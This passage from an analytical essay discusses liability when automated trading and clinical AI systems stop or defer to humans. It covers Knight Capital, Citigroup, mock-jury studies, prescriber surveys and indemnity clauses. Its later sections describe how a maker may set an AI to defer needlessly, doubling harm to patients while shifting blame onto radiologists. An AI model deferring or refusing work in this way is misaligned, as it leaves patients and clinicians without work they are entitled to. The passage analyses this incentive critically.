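| What the firm meant to do | Fill 212 customer orders | Sell $58 million of shares |
| What its systems did | Sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes | Sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes |
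| Warnings | 97 emails | 711 messages in one pop-up, then 284 alerts |
| Firm's loss | Over $460 million | $48 million |
| Penalties | $12 million | £61.6 million |

Knight had left old, unused code in its order system. In July 2012 the firm installed new software incorrectly, which brought the old code back into use. The system no longer detected when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others, according to the SEC order quoted by Courthouse News.

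The SEC penalised Knight under the market access rule, adopted in 2010. Brokers with access to an exchange must have controls that limit the risks to themselves, other traders and the market. The SEC (2013) found that Knight had no adequate check comparing the orders leaving its system with those that had entered it. Such a check should have caught the problem quickly, because the system sent an average of nearly 19,000 orders for each one it received. Knight's financial limits also couldn't block orders once the firm had exceeded its total capital threshold. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

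Keeping a log may not protect a firm that fails to act on it. Before the market opened, Knight's own system had sent staff 97 emails that identified an error. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. The SEC still treated them as a missed chance to prevent the disaster.

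Citigroup's error shows how a firm can have many controls and still fail to stop. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes what happened on 2 May 2022:

1. A trader in London typed the value of a group of shares into the box for the number of units. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares.
2. A pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the warnings that the system allowed traders to override.
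3. Two "hard blocks", which traders can't override, stopped $248 billion of the order.
4. A second pop-up showed the remaining total, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".
5. Further controls blocked a few orders, and $189 billion went to an algorithm that sells gradually over the day. As it sold, other controls suspended orders worth $163 billion.
6. The trader noticed the error and cancelled what was left, 14 minutes after placing the order.

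An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The team that was supposed to watch for trouble didn't pass on the alerts. Another team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

The two pop-ups were a form of deferral. The system detected a possible problem and left the decision to a person, but presented the problem so badly that the person approved the orders. The FCA criticised this design and the lack of a hard block on the total size of a group of orders, a control that Citigroup's New York desk had used since 2013. The firm had also loosened another control when markets became volatile early in the Covid-19 pandemic and had failed to review whether the new setting was still effective. The EU regulator's 2026 guidance on retesting after a threshold changes is aimed at a similar problem.

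The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it a further £33.9 million for breaching its rules, including those on algorithmic trading (*Final Notice*, 2024). This was the PRA's first action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

### Which way the law leans

For a broker that only executes orders, the law now tends to favour stopping. American courts have let such brokers refuse orders for almost any reason, while regulators in the US and Europe have punished firms whose controls let bad orders through. The fines can be large enough to affect a firm's decisions. Knight's penalty was a small fraction of its trading loss, but Citigroup's fines came to about $78 million at the exchange rate of the time, more than the $48 million it lost on the trades.

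None of this rewards a firm for recording its doubts. Robinhood's contract would have protected it even if it had kept no record of its reasons, and Apex won even though its reason for stopping was wrong. Regulators want a control that works, so a simple limit on order size could satisfy them better than a confidence score that a trader can override.

The law may even encourage brokers to stop too often. Suppose a broker's program detects a 5% chance of a fault that would cost the broker $40 million in losses and fines. Carrying on would have an expected cost of $2 million. Stopping for an hour would cost the broker $100,000 in lost business and its customers $3 million, a total of $3.1 million. Under Chow's rule, with the customers' losses included, the program should carry on. But the broker would have to bear only $100,000 of that total, so it would stop.

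Customers can leave a broker whose stop costs them money, but only if they find out about the stop. The Eleventh Circuit noted that Robinhood had suffered in "the court of public opinion". The EU requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market. This rule helps other traders, but it doesn't compensate a customer who couldn't sell.

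## Who is blamed after the machine has handed over?

In experiments, people tend to blame a doctor more for missing a problem when an AI found it. None of these experiments used an AI that abstained, so it is unclear whether jurors would be harsher or more lenient toward someone who received a deferred case. A contract can also make someone other than the person they blame pay. A maker that pays nothing after a deferral has a reason to build a system that defers too often.

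### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash so that the people inside don't take the full force. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish applied the idea to automation. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) explains that people in a "moral crumple zone" take the blame even for accidents outside their control. Their role in the accident draws attention away from the machine and its maker.

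One of Elish's examples is the handover on Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off because it no longer had reliable data. The pilots had to work out what was wrong at night, with little training in flying by hand at that height. They made serious mistakes in a handover they had not designed. They put the aircraft into a stall, and all 228 people on board died.

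Experiments on how people assign blame have had mixed results. *Hiding Behind Machines* mentions an experiment in which perceived responsibility and guilt were about the same in all-human teams and in teams of humans and machines. But *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that after a moral mistake, participants held a person more responsible if their teammate was an AI than if it was another human. This is surprising because people are often quick to blame an AI when they can.

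People may also put more blame on whoever acts last. In one scenario from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an AI told a person to make money, and the person decided on their own to hack banks. Another scenario reversed the roles, and in both cases participants put more blame on the one who did the hacking. After a handover, a person acts last, so this tendency would count against them. But hacking is deliberate, and people may be more forgiving of a surgeon who makes a mistake while trying to stop a bleed.

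The medical evidence fits Elish's idea better. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, quotes researchers at Johns Hopkins University who found that people consistently saw doctors as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers thought this was because people assume the doctor controls how the technology is used.

Doctors interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* expected to remain responsible for errors even though they don't control how AI tools work. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists worried about their legal position when they overrode the AI.

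Courts and regulators sometimes blame the company instead of the person who was using the system. After a Citigroup trader clicked through a badly designed warning, British regulators fined the bank for poor controls. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that American courts increasingly hold companies responsible for what their AI systems do.

### What prescribers would accept

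LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, surveyed 136 American prescribers, three quarters of them doctors, about AI that issues prescriptions without a doctor reviewing each one. Of those who answered, 67.4% would not permit this unless the system passed a case to a clinician whenever its confidence fell below a set threshold.

They also cared whether the confidence scores were reliable. They rated the safety of two systems that call for help against one that never does, on a five-point scale from "much worse" to "much better". The well-calibrated system averaged 3.71 and the poorly calibrated one 2.06, so they seem to have thought that calling for help at the wrong times was worse than never calling.

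About seven people (5.3%) wanted AI companies to be mainly responsible for setting the threshold. Another 59.5% preferred a regulator, an independent clinical board or a body representing several groups.

LaRocco and colleagues then described a patient who had a serious reaction to a drug that an AI had prescribed. In two of four scenarios, the AI did not consult the clinician. In the other two, it referred the case to the clinician, who agreed with the prescription and recorded why. Respondents rated the responsibility of five parties from 0 to 5. When the AI had referred the case, they gave the clinician 0.16 points more responsibility if the AI had been unsure than if it had been confident.

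The difference is small and comes from an exploratory comparison. It also doesn't measure the effect of deferring, because the AI referred the case in both scenarios. The clinician only had to approve the AI's choice, whereas a clinician who receives a case from an AI that abstains has to make the choice alone.

On average, respondents held organisations more responsible than individuals in all four scenarios. But the average for individuals combined the clinician with the patient, whom respondents blamed least, so it could hide a large share of blame for the clinician. Respondents could also face this kind of liability themselves, so they were not neutral.

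In the scenarios without a referral, respondents held the AI's developer 0.29 points more responsible when the AI had been confident than when it had been unsure. A court might well take the opposite view, because a system that prescribes after recording its uncertainty has gone ahead despite a warning.

Most respondents came from one university-associated hospital system, so the percentages may not hold for American prescribers in general. LaRocco and colleagues also expected some bias towards negative answers because the topic is polarising. They did not test whether clinicians would still accept more responsibility if they had too little time to review a case. One respondent wrote that providers "should be compensated" if they are taking liability.

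LaRocco and colleagues suggest dividing blame according to why the AI was unsure. If several treatments were reasonable and the clinician chose one, responsibility would rest more naturally with the clinician. If the AI had seen too few similar patients, more of it would rest with the developer. The principle is sensible, but current methods rarely separate the two kinds of uncertainty cleanly, so in a lawsuit the developer's expert would blame an ambiguous case and the clinician's expert would blame poor training data.

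### What mock jurors decided

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested how potential jurors judge radiologists who use AI. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 people read about a radiologist facing a lawsuit after missing a brain bleed, and 682 read about one facing a lawsuit after missing lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the case and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who sided with the plaintiff.

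| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and only 1% of its "all clear" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A radiologist who missed a problem was judged much more harshly if an AI had found it, but using an AI that also missed it made little difference.

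Disclosing the AI's error rates helped the defence in the brain case. If half of an AI's alarms are false, a radiologist has some reason to doubt any one of them. If an AI that is rarely wrong when it clears a scan also missed the bleed, the bleed was probably hard to see. The effects were smaller in the cancer case, where 73.1% still sided with the patient after learning that half of the alarms were false. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggested that people often assume AI "gets everything perfect" until someone tells them otherwise.

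Whether a radiologist reads a scan before seeing the AI's result also affects blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. The share who sided with the patient was 74.7% when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

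Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* used the same case as the researchers' earlier work, which allows a rough comparison between the experiments. When the radiologist read twice, the share of people siding with the patient fell to about the level without AI. The extra reading made the radiologist look more careful but changed neither the diagnosis nor the patient's brain damage.

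A real trial could turn out differently, because jurors would hear from experts, discuss the case with each other and have to decide whether the mistake caused the injury. Some countries leave liability to court-appointed experts instead of jurors (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). The experiments are still good evidence that an AI's answer can change how Americans judge the same human error.

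### If the AI had abstained

The AI gave an answer in all of these mock-jury experiments. The same was true of an earlier experiment with 2,000 American adults, in which an AI recommended a treatment and the doctor accepted or rejected it (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*). The results therefore can't show how jurors would treat a doctor whose AI had reported uncertainty.

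An abstention could help the doctor. Jurors penalised radiologists who contradicted a correct AI, and when the AI abstains, the radiologist has nothing to contradict. A defence lawyer could also argue that the scan was so difficult that even the AI couldn't read it. In that case, the share of jurors siding with the patient might be close to the 56.3% and 65.2% in the versions without AI, or lower.

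But a deferral can also look like a warning. The patient's lawyer could tell the jury that the machine had marked this scan as difficult and that the radiologist spent only 20 seconds on it. Jurors might then expect more care than they would for an ordinary scan.

The wording of the message could decide which argument works better. A radiologist who reads "This image is too blurred to assess" knows to get a better image, so ignoring the message would look careless. "No result available" doesn't indicate any danger. A maker might prefer the first message because it shifts more responsibility to the radiologist, but it is also better for the patient.

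Researchers could test this by adding a version in which the AI abstains. The existing experiments had roughly 130 people per version, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 17 percentage points. Reliably detecting a 10-point difference would require nearly 400 per version.

Until someone runs that experiment, a hospital shouldn't assume that a deferral protects its doctors from liability or exposes them to it. It can have doctors record what they checked on a deferred case, which would help answer a claim that they ignored the warning.

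### Who ends up paying

A jury's decision about blame doesn't always determine who pays, because a contract may include an indemnity clause, in which one party promises to cover another's losses from certain claims. Suppose a patient wins $1 million, and the jury finds the AI's maker 70% responsible and the hospital 30%. If the hospital had agreed to indemnify the maker for such claims, it would pay the whole $1 million.

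An indemnity can leave the developer legally responsible but make its customer pay, whereas the licence in the Alabama heart-screening case limited what the developer was responsible for.

Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted by Medical Brief, warned that the parties may blame each other and may already have contracts that reallocate liability. A patient can't normally see these contracts before suing, and may spend a long time in court while the hospital and the maker argue over who pays.

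An indemnity also protects a hospital only to the extent that the company giving it can pay. If a start-up with $200,000 in the bank and no insurance promises to cover a hospital's losses, the hospital would bear most of a $1 million loss itself. This is a good reason for the AMA's demand that AI companies carry adequate insurance.

Malpractice insurance pays most claims against a doctor, up to the policy's limit. But deferral could make the doctor look like a worse risk to insurers. Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans a day, 80 easy and 20 hard, and makes errors on 0.5% of the easy scans and 5% of the hard ones. That is 1.4 errors a day. If AI takes over the easy scans and the radiologist uses the time to read 60 hard ones, the radiologist will make three errors a day.

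The radiologist's skill hasn't changed, and patients may be better off because more hard scans get expert attention. But an insurer that sets premiums from past claims would see more than twice as many errors. Insurers would need to allow for case difficulty, and hospitals could help by recording which cases a machine had deferred.

### The AMA's division of responsibility

On 29 October 2026 the AMA published a framework for deciding who is responsible when clinical AI causes harm. It gives separate responsibilities to doctors, AI developers and the healthcare organisations that use the tools. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the AMA doesn't want doctors to be the safeguard against every harm the technology might cause, because they have little control over how it is developed and used. *AMA lays out who should be liable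 when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets indemnity clauses in vendors' contracts.

If a system deferred a scan, this approach would probably make the developer responsible for the confidence threshold, the hospital for having enough staff, and the radiologist for the medical judgement. But these responsibilities can overlap. Suppose a system defers a scan at 2 a.m. with the message "low confidence", and a radiologist with 200 scans waiting misses a bleed. A court would still have to decide how much the vague message, the staff shortage and the radiologist's rushed reading each contributed.

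The AMA also worries about cases where the doctor can't check what information the AI used. For example, an AI might make a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results. A system that defers such a case should list the missing results, because otherwise the doctor may make the same mistake.

Jesse Ehrenfeld, speaking for the AMA, told Law360 that principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards would make doctors solely liable when AI tools harm a patient. The AMA has an obvious interest in reducing doctors' liability, but its objection to sole liability is reasonable. Cohen was also surprised by the federation's emphasis on doctors. He thought hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI badly.

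### Why a maker might defer too often

A maker that cares only about its own money would apply Chow's rule to its own costs and ignore everyone else's. It would defer when

probability of error × maker's cost per error > maker's cost per deferral.

In the earlier reading-room example, an error costs 100 units and a deferral costs 4, so the machine should defer when its chance of error is above 4%. Suppose the maker pays for all the harm from its machine's errors and none of the harm after a deferral, but loses a fee of 0.5 units for each deferred scan. The maker then does best if the machine defers whenever its chance of error is above 0.5%.

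The difference matters for scans on which the machine has, say, a 2% chance of error, the same as the radiologist. For 1,000 such scans, the costs are:

| | Harm to patients | Cost to the maker |
|---|---|---|
| Machine decides | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Machine defers | 4,000 | 500 |

Deferring to radiologists doubles the harm because patients wait longer and suffer just as many errors. But it saves the maker 1,500 units, and the radiologists become responsible for the errors.

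Bernstein told Bettelheim that fear of liability could encourage defensive medicine, in which doctors order extra scans and tests to protect themselves. If radiologists did this for 10% of the deferred scans, 100 patients would have tests they might not need.

A maker can also have an incentive to defer too rarely. If a licence leaves it paying for only 10% of the harm from its machine's errors, its cost per error falls from 100 to 10. With the same lost fee, it would defer only when the chance of error is above 5%, which is slightly less often than it should. A maker is therefore most likely to defer too often when it is fully liable for the machine's decisions and not liable after a handover.

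This incentive is probably weaker in surgery. The maker designs the handover, and a court could hold the maker liable if a badly designed handover injures the patient. Hospitals would also soon stop buying a robot that halted whenever its chance of error passed 0.5%.

### Making needless deferral less attractive

A court or a contract could make the maker share the cost of what happens after a deferral. If the maker in the reading-room example paid half of that cost, its threshold would rise from 0.5% to 2.5%. If it paid all of it, the threshold would be 4.5%, close to the right level. But the maker would then be paying for the radiologists' mistakes, and the radiologists might have less reason to be careful.

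A hospital could instead pay the maker more for each scan the machine decides. If the maker lost 4 units by deferring, its threshold would be 4%, which is the correct level. If it lost 10, the threshold would be 10%, and the machine would decide many scans that it should defer. A cap on the deferral rate has a similar weakness, because a system that had reached its cap would have to decide the next scan however unsure it was.

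Most respondents in LaRocco and colleagues' survey seemed to favour taking the choice of threshold away from the maker. The hospital isn't an ideal replacement, because it pays for its radiologists' errors and might want the machine to keep too many cases. An independent board would have less to gain either way, but it would need the maker's data and the hospital's figures on delays and errors.

Whoever sets the threshold needs to know what happens to deferred cases. The machine could record an answer for each one without showing it to the radiologist. If these hidden answers were as accurate as the radiologists' readings, the deferrals were adding delay without improving accuracy.

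These hidden answers could create a new legal risk for the radiologists. If a radiologist missed a bleed that the machine had detected but not reported, the patient's lawyer would want to show the jury the machine's answer. The mock-jury results suggest that this could seriously damage the radiologist's defense, even though the radiologist never saw the answer. Many American states already keep hospitals' internal reviews of doctors' work out of malpractice trials, and lawmakers could give records of the hidden answers similar protection. But the protection should not cover the machine's maker, because the records could show that the maker had set the threshold to avoid liability.
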